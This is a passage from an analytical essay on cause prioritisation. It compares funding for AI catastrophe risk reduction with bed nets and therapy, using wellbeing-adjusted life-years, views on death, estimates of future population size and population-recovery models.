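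The therapy estimate is also less certain than it looks. The Institute credited StrongMinds with 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 in 2022 and now credits it with 40. GiveWell disputed the earlier analysis. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a workshop briefing from a group that evaluates research, lists GiveWell's concerns. Many trials measure symptoms of depression rather than life satisfaction, so researchers must convert one into the other. They must also guess how long the benefit lasts. Participants may report improvement to please the interviewer, and journals may favour positive results. If the true effect were half as large, R against therapy at a neutral point of 2 would be 5.7.

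The possibility of very long lives after AI matters much more in the comparison with therapy than in the comparison with nets. A child saved by a net might also live for centuries, so the extra years add to both sides and mostly cancel. Therapy saves few lives, so it gains little from longer lifespans. At a neutral point of 2, a 10% chance that survivors get 1,400 years raises R against therapy from 2.8 to about 12.

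### How bad is death?

All the WELLBY figures above are based on *deprivationism*, the view that a death is as bad as the loss of all the wellbeing the person would have had. On this view, the deaths of the youngest are the worst. Deprivationism also needs a sharp line at which death starts to be bad. If that line is birth, death goes from being no loss just before birth to the greatest possible loss just after.

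The time-relative interest account avoids the sharp line by giving less weight to the deaths of small children. In the simple versions that Plant and colleagues use, the weight rises steadily until the age of 5, 15 or 25. Saving a five-year-old who would live another 65 years then counts as 65, 21 or 12 years, respectively. One objection is that the account implies a pregnant woman would do little wrong by taking a drug that cures her but causes severe birth defects, because the foetus has only a weak interest in its future.

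Epicureans deny that death is bad for the person who dies. They ask when the harm could happen and why not existing after death should be worse than not existing before birth. Most people find this view hard to believe, but philosophers still disagree about how to answer the two questions.

The ranking of global health programmes depends on which of these accounts is used. In the 2022 analysis, with deprivationism and a neutral point of 0, $1,000 bought 90 WELLBYs through nets, 77 through therapy and 8 through cash. On the Epicurean view, the figure for nets fell to about 7, all from less grief and higher incomes. Nets beat therapy only under deprivationism with a neutral point below 1. Using the running example's $5,000 per death averted and the newer therapy estimate raises that threshold to about 1.6.

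An AI catastrophe would kill mostly adults, so the time-relative account reduces the value of preventing one far less than it reduces the value of nets. The table uses a neutral point of 2 and assumes that nets save five-year-olds and that the world's population is spread evenly between ages 0 and 80, as in the rough illustration for life-years. For simplicity, it also assumes that the weight on a death rises in a straight line with age from birth.

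| Age at which a death gets full weight | Years counted for a saved child | Years counted per person in a catastrophe | R against nets at 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth (deprivationism) | 60 | 40 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 12 | 29 | 14 |

AI work ranks above bed nets in the bottom row, though adding the grief and income effects brings R back down to about 7. Against therapy, R falls from 2.8 to 2.0, because therapy's value doesn't drop when deaths count for less.

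The Epicurean view, on which death is not bad for the person who dies, ranks global health above AI risk. Bednets still do good by preventing grief, but preventing a painless extinction would not, because nobody would be left to grieve. Therapy and cash transfers would also do far more good than work on AI risk.

That changes if the catastrophe leaves people alive but worse off. Counting lives or life-years gives such an outcome no weight, but WELLBYs can measure it. If permanent disempowerment lowered everyone's life satisfaction by one point for their remaining 40 years, the loss would be 328 billion WELLBYs, regardless of the neutral point or one's view of death. With a neutral point of 2, a fall of 3.5 points would be as bad for existing people as extinction, and a larger fall would be worse. Nobody has good evidence about how satisfied people would be in such a world.

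### Can the scores support these comparisons?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is as good as a rise from 7 to 8, but people's answers show only the order of the scores, not the size of the steps. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that stretching parts of the scale can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Other researchers replied that the distortions needed to cause such reversals are implausible. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald also found that people's scores predict actions such as leaving a job or a partner, and that the relationship is roughly linear.

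Moderate distortions in the wellbeing scale don't change R much. With a neutral point of 2, R against nets rises from 3.8 to 4.4 if true wellbeing grows with the square of the score, which makes steps near the top larger, and falls to 3.6 if wellbeing grows with the square root. If therapy lifts people from 4 to 5, R against therapy is 2.4 under the square and 3.2 under the square root.

People may also use the scale differently. The Unjournal distinguishes people who always answer higher or lower than others from people who use more or less of the scale's range. Someone who always answers a point too low doesn't distort the result of a therapy trial, because the error is the same before and after treatment. The error does matter for saving lives, because the value of a life saved depends on the person's level of wellbeing. If people in net-receiving countries are as well off as the world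 average but report lower scores, R against nets is 2.7 at any neutral point below 5.5, the same as for life-years.

People differ in how much of the scale they use, which distorts therapy results too, because the same reported gain can stand for a large or a small improvement. Therapy may even change how patients judge their lives, so part of the reported gain could be a change of standards, a problem that a randomised trial can't remove.

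People may also overrate their lives because they are biased towards happy memories or reluctant to admit to misery. A reader of Gregory Lewis's 2018 estimate doubted that the average life is good at all. Lewis replied that most people in nearly every country surveyed called themselves happy, and that doubts about whether living is good for a drowning child don't make us hesitate to save the child. The reader then objected that people may have evolved to overestimate the value of their own lives.

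If everyone overstates their score by the same amount, the effect is the same as raising the neutral point by that amount. With a neutral point of 2 and scores one point too high, R against nets rises from 3.8 to 4.6, and R against therapy falls from 2.8 to 2.0. Therapy would come out ahead at the middle estimate only if scores were more than two points too high.

### Lives below the neutral point

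A neutral point of 4 is above the average score in Congo, where GiveWell made its largest grant. At that neutral point, the grant would do harm if judged only by the lives it saves. Even with a neutral point of 2, the average life in Afghanistan is below neutral. Our World in Data (2025) reports that two thirds of Afghans rated their lives 0 or 1. In calculating the loss from extinction, the deaths of people below the neutral point would likewise offset part of the loss from everyone else's deaths.

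An average score is a weak basis for concluding that a stranger's life is not worth saving. Rwandans' average life satisfaction is about 3, yet 90% of them say they are happy or very happy. Plant and colleagues also cite a Swedish study of elderly people whose health was rated as worse than death on a standard measure. Of those people, 45% said they were happy or fairly happy.

Some people would avoid the problem by giving every saved year the same value, whoever lives it. Plant and colleagues object that this is hard to reconcile with counting quality when we improve lives. We would need two different rules to value an operation that both lengthens a life and relieves pain. A donor who accepts the inconsistency gets R = 2.7 against nets, because the comparison returns to counting life-years.

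A deeper problem is whether good lives can make up for terrible ones at all. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) sets out an argument from plausible principles that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for suffering beyond a certain depth. If so, a positive total of WELLBYs doesn't show that the survival of the world's population is good, because some people may be suffering that badly. One can reject a premise of the argument, but adding up WELLBYs already assumes that enough good lives outweigh any bad one.

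## How large is the lead when the unit is a share of future value?

The calculations so far have counted only people alive today. A share of future value also counts everyone who might live later. Suppose that if humanity avoids extinction, another 100 trillion people (10¹⁴) will live, all with equally good lives. The 8.2 billion people alive now are less than 0.01% of that total, so extinction in the near future would destroy practically all future value. If we count only the direct benefit to the person saved, averting one death preserves one part in 100 trillion of that value. Spending $1 billion on global health averts 200,000 deaths, which preserves two billionths of it.

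Counting 10¹⁴ lives instead of 8.2 billion raises the stakes of extinction about 12,000 times but doesn't change the number of lives malaria nets save. The break-even risk reduction falls from 0.0024 percentage points to 0.0000002, and R at the middle estimate rises from 4 to about 50,000. If $1 billion bought a reduction of only 0.0001 percentage points, a tenth of the low end of the working range, R would still be 500.

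### Estimates of the future's size

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) finds that the future could hold a large number of lives even if humanity never leaves Earth. It supposes that a billion people live here at any one time for the billion years that the planet stays habitable. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years, which is within the usual lifespan of a mammal species. Both papers also consider settling space and running conscious minds on computers.

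| Scenario | Assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ lives per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth (Bostrom) | A billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ lives per century for 10 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Reachable universe, biological people (Bostrom) | 10³⁴ years of life | about 10³² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ lives per century for 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ |
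| Reachable universe, computer minds (Bostrom) | 10⁵⁴ years of experience | 10⁵² |

Nobody knows which scenario will happen, so the comparison needs an expected number of lives, which depends mostly on the largest scenarios. A one-in-a-billion chance of the Solar System scenario adds 10¹⁸ expected lives, far more than the Earth scenarios contain. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper calculates 10¹⁴ differently, from a 0.1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years.

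Greaves and MacAskill compare the causes directly. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of the cases. That is a fall of 0.001 percentage points, the bottom of the working range. They take bed nets to save a life for $4,000. The table shows the expected number of lives that $100 saves:

| $100 spent on | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
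|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the first column, AI safety is ahead of nets by 4,000 to 1, but nets are slightly ahead of pandemic work and about 800 times ahead of the asteroid search. Counting future people therefore doesn't put every way of preventing extinction ahead of global health. AI safety leads because of the assumed fall in risk, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for such figures.

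### Losing control without dying

When the unit is a share of future value, a catastrophe that leaves everyone alive but permanently powerless also counts. Bostrom describes three ways to lose most of the future's value without extinction: humanity never develops its full technological abilities, develops them but builds a badly flawed civilisation, or builds a good one and later ruins it. He considers all three comparable in seriousness to extinction.

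Changing the unit matters for anyone who expects an AI takeover to spare many people. On Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, a 10% risk of takeover means an expected loss of 5% of present lives. If the world after a takeover is worth nothing, the same risk means an expected loss of 10% of future value.

The future after an AI takeover might be worth something, even if the takeover kills every human. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the AI system could go on to settle the stars, and that its workforce of other AIs might have lives that matter morally. If such a future were 30% as good as the one it replaced, the loss would be 70%, and R would fall from 50,000 to 35,000. Only someone who expects AI successors to do about as well as humanity would have to rethink the ranking for this reason.

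### The argument from future value

The argument for putting AI risk far ahead has four premises:

1. Future people count as much as people alive today.
2. There will be a very large number of them if no catastrophe happens.
3. Preventing an AI catastrophe secures that future.
4. The effect lasts, instead of fading as other events overtake it.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend the premise of equality in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* by arguing that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. The strict person-affecting view rejects this and gives future people no weight, which returns R to 4. But even a small weight restores most of the lead. If a future person counts for one five-hundredth of a present one, R is still about 100 with 10¹⁴ future lives.

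A constant discount rate reduces R much more, because it compounds. At 1% a year, an endless series of centuries with ten billion lives each counts for only as much as ten billion lives today, and R is about 9. But the same rate implies that one death now outweighs about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which most people who care about future generations at all would find hard to accept. A donor can reasonably doubt that future people count at all, but it is hard to defend the view that they do count and yet matter this much less because they are born later.

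### Will there be that many people?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such estimates describe how many people a place could hold rather than how many will live there. People in rich countries have few children even though they could afford many. Worldwide, women now have about 2.3 children each, compared with more than 5 in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then shrink.

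Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe, if the birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman. At 1.8 children, the total is still only about 30 billion. R at the middle estimate is then between 14 and 19, counting present people too, so AI risk still leads but no longer dominates.

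Groups that have many children might eventually make up most of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' wish for large families, and that the process would take centuries. Birth rates kept falling even after washing machines and disposable nappies made raising children easier, so new technology that makes it easier still may not reverse the decline either.

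Even if humanity settles space, the case for long-term projects over global health still depends on a low risk of extinction. Thorstad discusses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a long-term project beats a global health project only if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the risk must be below about 0.15% per century.

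These are good reasons to think the most likely future has far fewer than 10¹⁴ lives, but they don't settle the expected number. Someone who trusts the demographers but sees a 1% chance of 10¹⁴ lives should expect about a trillion, which gives an R of about 500. Projections of birth rates over thousands of years seem far too uncertain to rule out a 1% chance of recovery. Digital minds make it even harder to put an upper limit on the number, since people could copy them without raising children. Thorstad agrees that digital populations might expand much more readily than human ones.

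Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that corrections of a few orders of magnitude hardly matter when there could be 10⁵² future people. The arithmetic is right, but some donors distrust arguments that, like this one, depend on small chances of vast value.

### Does preventing one catastrophe secure the future?

Bostrom calculated that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad thinks this reduction sounds small but would be an enormous achievement. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity must keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

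The sum is still correct if people who survive this century can expect 10¹⁶ descendants. But they can expect that many only if later risk is extremely low, and nothing we do about AI this year makes that risk low enough.

Other dangers also remain after a donor has reduced one of them. Thorstad illustrates this with an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a pandemic that ends humanity by 1% in relative terms. One of their three models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. Thorstad makes two corrections:

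| Assumption | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Humanity also faces other risks, for a total of 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| The spending also lowers pandemic risk only in this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Global health saves a life-year for about $83 in the running example. Pandemic work costs slightly less than that per life-year before the two corrections and at least 400 times as much after them.

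### If the risk stays the same forever

A simple model shows how much depends on later centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord developed it, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, draws out its consequences. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

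v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 10% per century, the future is worth only nine centuries like this one, however long Earth stays habitable.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Every term in the sum contains that chance as a factor, so the total becomes

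v(1 − r + fr)/r.

Subtracting the original value leaves frv/r, which is just **fv**.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. If we measure the reduction in percentage points instead, its value is Δp × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century, so each point is worth less when the risk is high. People who argue for AI safety by stressing how dangerous the coming centuries will be may therefore be weakening their own case.

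We can apply this at the point where the causes tie on present lives, a fall in risk of 0.0024 percentage points. With a risk of 10% per century, f is 0.00024. Ten billion people living through a century make v equal to 10¹² life-years. The gain is

0.00024 × 10¹² ≈ 240 million life-years,

and global health saves 12 million. AI risk leads by about 20 times. With 10¹⁴ future lives and no later risk, the same fall in risk put it ahead by 12,000 times, and with 10²⁴ lives by more than 100 trillion.

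The ratio of 20 is the product of three factors. At this fall in risk, AI work saves two thirds as many life-years as global health does, counting only people now alive. Counting everyone who will live during this century triples the ratio to 2. Surviving the century secures ten expected centuries instead of one, which multiplies the ratio by ten, to 20.

| Risk in every century | R at 0.0024 points | R at 0.01 points |
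|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 42 |
| 10% | 20 | 83 |
| 1% | 200 | 830 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 8,300 |

Even with a permanent 10% risk, including future people moves AI risk from a tie with global health to a clear lead. At the bottom of the working range, 0.001 points, R is 8 and the two causes are competitive with each other.

A lead of only 20 depends on a modest population as well as a lasting risk. Growth in population or wellbeing would increase it. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the 20 becomes 200. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it becomes about 3,900. Digital minds could increase the lead even more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that Earth could support 10¹⁴ digital lives per century, and if it did so from the start, the 20 would become 200,000.

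It also needs several other assumptions. Muñoz Morán lists them in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* and relaxes most of them. In this version, the risk and the value can differ from year to year, and a project's effect can last any length of time. For example, a law that the next government repeals might lower the risk for five years, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

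### Can the effect last?

Most of what people do today makes little predictable difference in a thousand years, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some conditions persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by an advanced AI could be another, since such a system could copy itself, watch for rebellion and never die of old age.

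This shows that failure would last, but not that success would, because people who survive this century can still destroy themselves in the next. Lowering later risks moderately would also help less than one might expect. In the simple model, cutting the risk by a fraction f in *every* century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth only five ninths of a century, and a cut of nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. Without rapid growth, a lead in the thousands requires later risk to fall almost to zero.

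### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the current period, which they see as unusually dangerous. This view is called the *time of perils* hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea, suggesting that a civilisation learns how to destroy itself before it learns to control that power.

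Suppose the danger lasts N centuries at risk r and then drops to a lower level, s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries and is never more than fv. The rest is the chance that our action makes the difference this century and humanity then survives the remaining danger, multiplied by the value of the safe future. With a present risk of 10% and the same fall of 0.0024 points, R is:

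| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 185 | 91 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 800 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 18,000 | 7,900 | 137 |

The danger must therefore be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. They should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they had left.

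Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough, and examines three reasons for expecting it to:

- **Humanity may grow wiser.** Ord hopes that it will become more patient and united. Thorstad finds the story short on detail and the likely gains too small. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many citizens to protect as they do. Going from a 10% risk to 0.01% requires a thousandfold fall.
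- **Richer societies may buy more safety.** In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, further consumption matters less as people get richer and staying alive matters more, so they move labour and research into safety. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worries are about new technology, and it assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, which countries have reasons not to do.
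- **People may settle other planets.** That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, against one in six for the total. A hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the danger. A superintelligence that shared human values might detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Humanity might also have to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist. If the arrival goes well, the dangerous period could be over within a century.

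But advanced AI could also speed up the invention of new weapons, and several competing systems might be no better at keeping the peace than several competing countries. A single system strong enough to prevent every disaster could also enforce a tyranny. Nobody has shown that a stable and safe arrangement is possible, or that the world would choose it.

But the large lead doesn't require anyone to think the hypothesis is probable. A reader of Thorstad's blog series made this point by giving a 5% chance to a future with ten dangerous centuries at 10% risk each and a one-in-a-million risk per century after that. With a billion lives per century, removing one part in 100 million of this century's risk would save about 19,000 expected lives. (The reader got 70,000, apparently by mistake.) A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, likewise preferred Tarsney's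 approach because Tarsney treats the long-run risk as uncertain instead of choosing one value.

The same reasoning works in the running example, where either risk falls to 0.01% after ten dangerous centuries or it stays at 10% forever. At the present-lives break-even, a 5% chance of the safer future gives an R of about 410, and a 1% chance gives about 100. At the middle estimate, a 1% chance gives about 400. It seems overconfident to give the safer future less than a 1% chance when humanity has never faced superintelligence before. Thorstad's criticisms remove the astronomical numbers unless one adds further assumptions about growth, but for someone who accepts the total view, AI risk probably still dominates when global health gets credit only for its direct effects.

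### How good is the future that survival secures?

Treating every future life as equally good ignores how good a future the survivors create. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, the source of the earlier example of a future 10% as good as the best feasible one, compare making survival more likely with making the future better if we survive.

In that example, removing all the risk gains 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible, without changing the risk, raises its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives. That gains 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

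MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think quality may be so low because only a narrow range of possible futures comes close to the best. A world without poverty, disease or war could still fall far short of what is possible, for instance if it rested on a moral mistake that its inhabitants didn't notice. Getting close to the best would probably require many people to recognise and pursue what is best, or at least to strike bargains with those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen by default.

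The 10% compares the surviving future with a better one, so it isn't a reason to divide AI risk's lead over global health by ten. A future of 10¹⁴ good lives contains just as many good lives whether or not something better was possible. MacAskill also makes a point that does reduce the lead, which is that a world that needs rescuing from extinction is likely to be badly coordinated and reckless, so its future may be worse than average. If it is half as good, R is half as large. R could even become negative if future lives were bad on the whole, because preventing extinction would then do harm. Greaves and MacAskill assume that lives are good on average.

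The essays mainly affect what a donor who values the future should fund. On MacAskill's numbers, a percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as a percentage point of survival. If $1 billion can lower the risk by 0.01 points, spending it on quality would do as much good by raising quality only 0.00125 points. MacAskill suggests preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, giving AI systems good values as well as making them obedient, and settling early who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. Much of this is work on AI, but its aim is broader than preventing death or disempowerment.

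MacAskill thinks that improving a distant future that would be fine anyway is more neglected than preventing disasters, because fewer people already want to do it. He thinks the strongest objection to working on such improvements is that nobody knows whether the work can succeed. For that reason he places the two kinds of work in the same range of priority and doesn't claim that improving the future comes first. His caution is sensible, since estimates of how much risk a dollar removes are already guesses, and no comparable estimates exist for how much a dollar improves the next million years.

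## Does the lead shrink when global health's own long-run effects are counted?

With 10¹⁴ future lives, AI risk reduction came out about 50,000 times ahead of global health. That calculation included every generation that a catastrophe would have prevented, but it counted a child saved from malaria as one life. The child may well grow up to have children and grandchildren. Anyone who counts future people should count these descendants too, along with global health's other long-run effects.

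### Do populations recover?

Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard economic models of population to examine this question in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*. They grant that a good life is equally valuable whenever it is lived, and that most lives will probably be in the far future.

Alexandrie and Eden start from Derek Parfit's claim that a catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people, because only extinction rules out all later generations. This claim assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild the population, which Alexandrie and Eden call *Recovery*. Without Recovery, losing 99% of people today could mean losing 99% of all future people. Saving lives today would likewise leave the population larger in later generations.

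Alexandrie and Eden measure how long such effects last with the *long-term value ratio*. This is the percentage of all present and future lives that an event destroys, divided by the percentage of present lives it destroys. Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and reduces the total number of present and future lives by 2%, its ratio is 0.2. If the population instead stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1.

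They derive this measure from a model in which governments care only about people alive today and divide their money sensibly between dangers. Let Cᵢ′ be the change in the probability of danger i that the last dollar brings about, and Uᵢ − U₀ the change in present lives if the danger strikes. Governments shift money until

Cᵢ′ × (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ

for every danger, where λ is the same number each time. A donor who counts all generations cares about Wᵢ − W₀, the change in present and future lives. For this donor, the last dollar is worth

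Cᵢ′ × (Wᵢ − W₀) = λ × (Wᵢ − W₀)/(Uᵢ − U₀),

so the long-term value ratio alone decides which danger to work on.

Real governments don't spend like this. The United States values a life at about $10 million when it sets safety rules and at perhaps $0.75 million when it looks for asteroids, while nets save a life for $5,000. Two programmes with the same long-term value ratio can therefore differ enormously in what a dollar achieves. The ratio is still useful here, because multiplying by it turns the comparison for present lives into one for all generations:

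long-run R = present-lives R × (ratio for AI work ÷ ratio for global health).

AI work that prevents extinction has a ratio of 1, and R for present lives was about 4 at the middle estimate. The remaining step is to find the ratio for global health.

### What the population models imply

Suppose half the world's people die and all the farms and factories survive. Each remaining worker has twice as much land and machinery, so wages rise, as they seem to have done in Europe after the Black Death. Alexandrie and Eden use three models to consider how this would affect *fertility*, the number of children people have.

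In the *social determinants model*, people aim for the family size their culture considers normal. Higher wages don't change that target, so the population stays 50% smaller than it would have been, and the ratio is 1.

The *Malthusian model* assumes that natural resources limit the population. After some people die, the survivors each have more resources and can raise more children, so the population grows back to its old limit. The longer humanity lasts after that, the closer the ratio gets to zero.

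The Barro-Becker model is the one economists most often use for modern fertility. It has no fixed limit on resources. Higher wages let parents afford more children, but also increase the earnings they lose by spending time raising them. With standard values for the model's inputs, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers if the initial loss is below about 13%. Above that, people have so few children that the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. This amplification is strongest when about 35% of people die. Alexandrie and Eden caution that the result shows only that such amplification is possible.

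These results apply to what Alexandrie calls a pure population shock, such as a pandemic that leaves buildings and machines intact. An asteroid or a nuclear war might instead destroy people and capital in equal proportion. Each survivor then has as much capital as before and earns the same wage, so in all three models people have no economic reason to change how many children they have. The population stays permanently smaller, provided natural resources shrink by the same proportion.

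Malaria nets add people without adding capital. In the Barro-Becker model, a change this small should partly fade, which puts the ratio for nets between 0 and 1. Alexandrie and Eden therefore propose combining nets with investment. World income per person is about $12,000 a year, of which a third, or $4,000, comes from capital. If capital earns 10% a year before depreciation, there is about $40,000 of it per person. Saving a life and providing that person's share of capital costs $5,000 + $40,000 = $45,000, and the money invested must be money that someone would otherwise have spent on consumption.

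At that price, $100 saves 0.0022 of a life, out of 8 billion people alive today. A permanent population increase of the same proportion would add about 275 billion lives to a future of 10²⁴. For the same $100, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated 200 million lives through pandemic work and 300,000 through the asteroid search, so nets with capital do over 1,000 times better than either. Alexandrie and Eden don't compare nets with AI safety, for which Greaves and MacAskill estimated 1 trillion lives. That is almost four times as many as nets with capital would add, even though it assumes the smallest fall in risk in the working range. At the middle estimate, AI work adds about 36 times as many lives as nets with capital.

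The two economists present this sum only as an illustration. It requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely, and they admit that the combined programme may be politically impractical.

### The running example with descendants

Spending $1 billion on nets saves 200,000 people, or 0.0024% of the world's population. With 10¹⁴ future lives, AI work at the middle estimate saves an expected 10 billion. The comparison depends on how long the 0.0024% lasts:

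| Effect of the saved lives on later population | Lives added in total | R at 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants not counted | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| The increase halves in each generation as numbers return to a fixed limit | 400,000 | 25,000 |
| The population stays 0.0024% larger for good | 2.4 billion | 4 |

If the population increase is permanent, R is the same as for present lives, from 0.4 to 41 across the working range. The size of the future multiplies both sides, so it nearly cancels out, much as very long lifespans did when we counted life-years. If the population instead returns to a fixed limit, AI risk keeps nearly all of its lead.

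Someone unsure which of these is right should average the lives added, weighting each estimate by its probability. A 10% chance that the increase is permanent gives an R of about 41, and a 1% chance gives about 400. So even for a donor who strongly doubts that the increase is permanent, R is still far below 50,000.

This averaging assumes that the future is equally large whether or not resources limit the population, which is doubtful. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that resource-limited futures may contain most of the expected value, because populations that grow until they run out of resources are very large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that only 30 billion more people will be born and that saving lives permanently raises this number. In the remaining 10%, resources limit the number of future lives to 10¹⁴. R is then about 1,100, even though the increase is probably permanent.

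### Do parents have fewer children when more survive?

Saving a child's life adds to the population only if the parents don't have one fewer child as a result. Roodman (2014) reviewed the evidence in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, while the number of children a woman could expect to lose before they turned 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.2. Births fell about twice as much as deaths, but Roodman rejects the inference that saving one child prevents two births, because education, incomes and contraception also changed, and because women who have fewer children have fewer to lose.

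Roodman estimates that where women have about two children each, parents who lose a child usually have another, so saving a child hardly changes population size. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where couples did little to limit family size, each child saved prevents a third to a half of a birth on average. If the remaining increase in population were permanent, R would be between 6 and 8. If parents in the countries that receive nets offset 90% of the lives saved, R would be 41.

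If fewer births completely offset the lives saved, there would be no extra descendants. On the total view, most of the direct benefit would also disappear, because the saved child lives in place of a brother or sister who is never born. The family would still be spared the grief of losing a child, but nets would add almost nothing to the total number of lives.

Evidence on bed nets doesn't settle the question. *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility* (Wilde, Apouey and colleagues, 2020) uses data from 35 African countries to compare regions as nets arrived. The campaigns cut the chance of dying before age five by 11.5%. They also raised fertility by 0.71 births per woman, although women used more contraception and said they wanted fewer children. Better health probably made it easier to conceive. The increase lasted only one to three years before turning into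 a decrease, and nobody will know the effect on final family size until the women finish having children.

In *Seeking ripple effects*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that global health reliably strengthens humanity in the long run, partly by sustaining its population. A reader replied that bed nets might reduce the population instead. On the reader's figures, saving one life takes enough nets to cover about 1,100 girls and women. If they had one fewer child among them, the population gain from the life saved would disappear. That would be a 0.02% drop from the average of 4.5 children per woman in low-income countries, which is too small for any study of births to detect.

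Chappell answered that there is no good reason to expect parents to avert more than one birth for each child saved. Roodman notes that they might, because parents who fear losing children may have extra ones as insurance and stop once survival seems safe. But Roodman concludes that births rarely fall by more than one for each life saved. The best guess is therefore that nets increase the population, but by less than the number of lives they save.

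### What will limit the future population?

In the online discussion *Is existential risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a reader argued that groups with many children will eventually push the population up to whatever resources allow, so a few more people today would make no lasting difference. Few economists think natural resources limit the population today. Industry uses them far more efficiently than in Malthus's time, and fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. But the reader's argument concerns the next 100,000 years or more.

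Alexandrie, like Thorstad, replied that birth rates tend to fall in those groups too. He added that humanity may not last long enough for selection to matter. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is 0.004%. This is a fair reply, but it implies a much shorter future, and a shorter future had already cut AI risk's lead to about 830 before we counted descendants.

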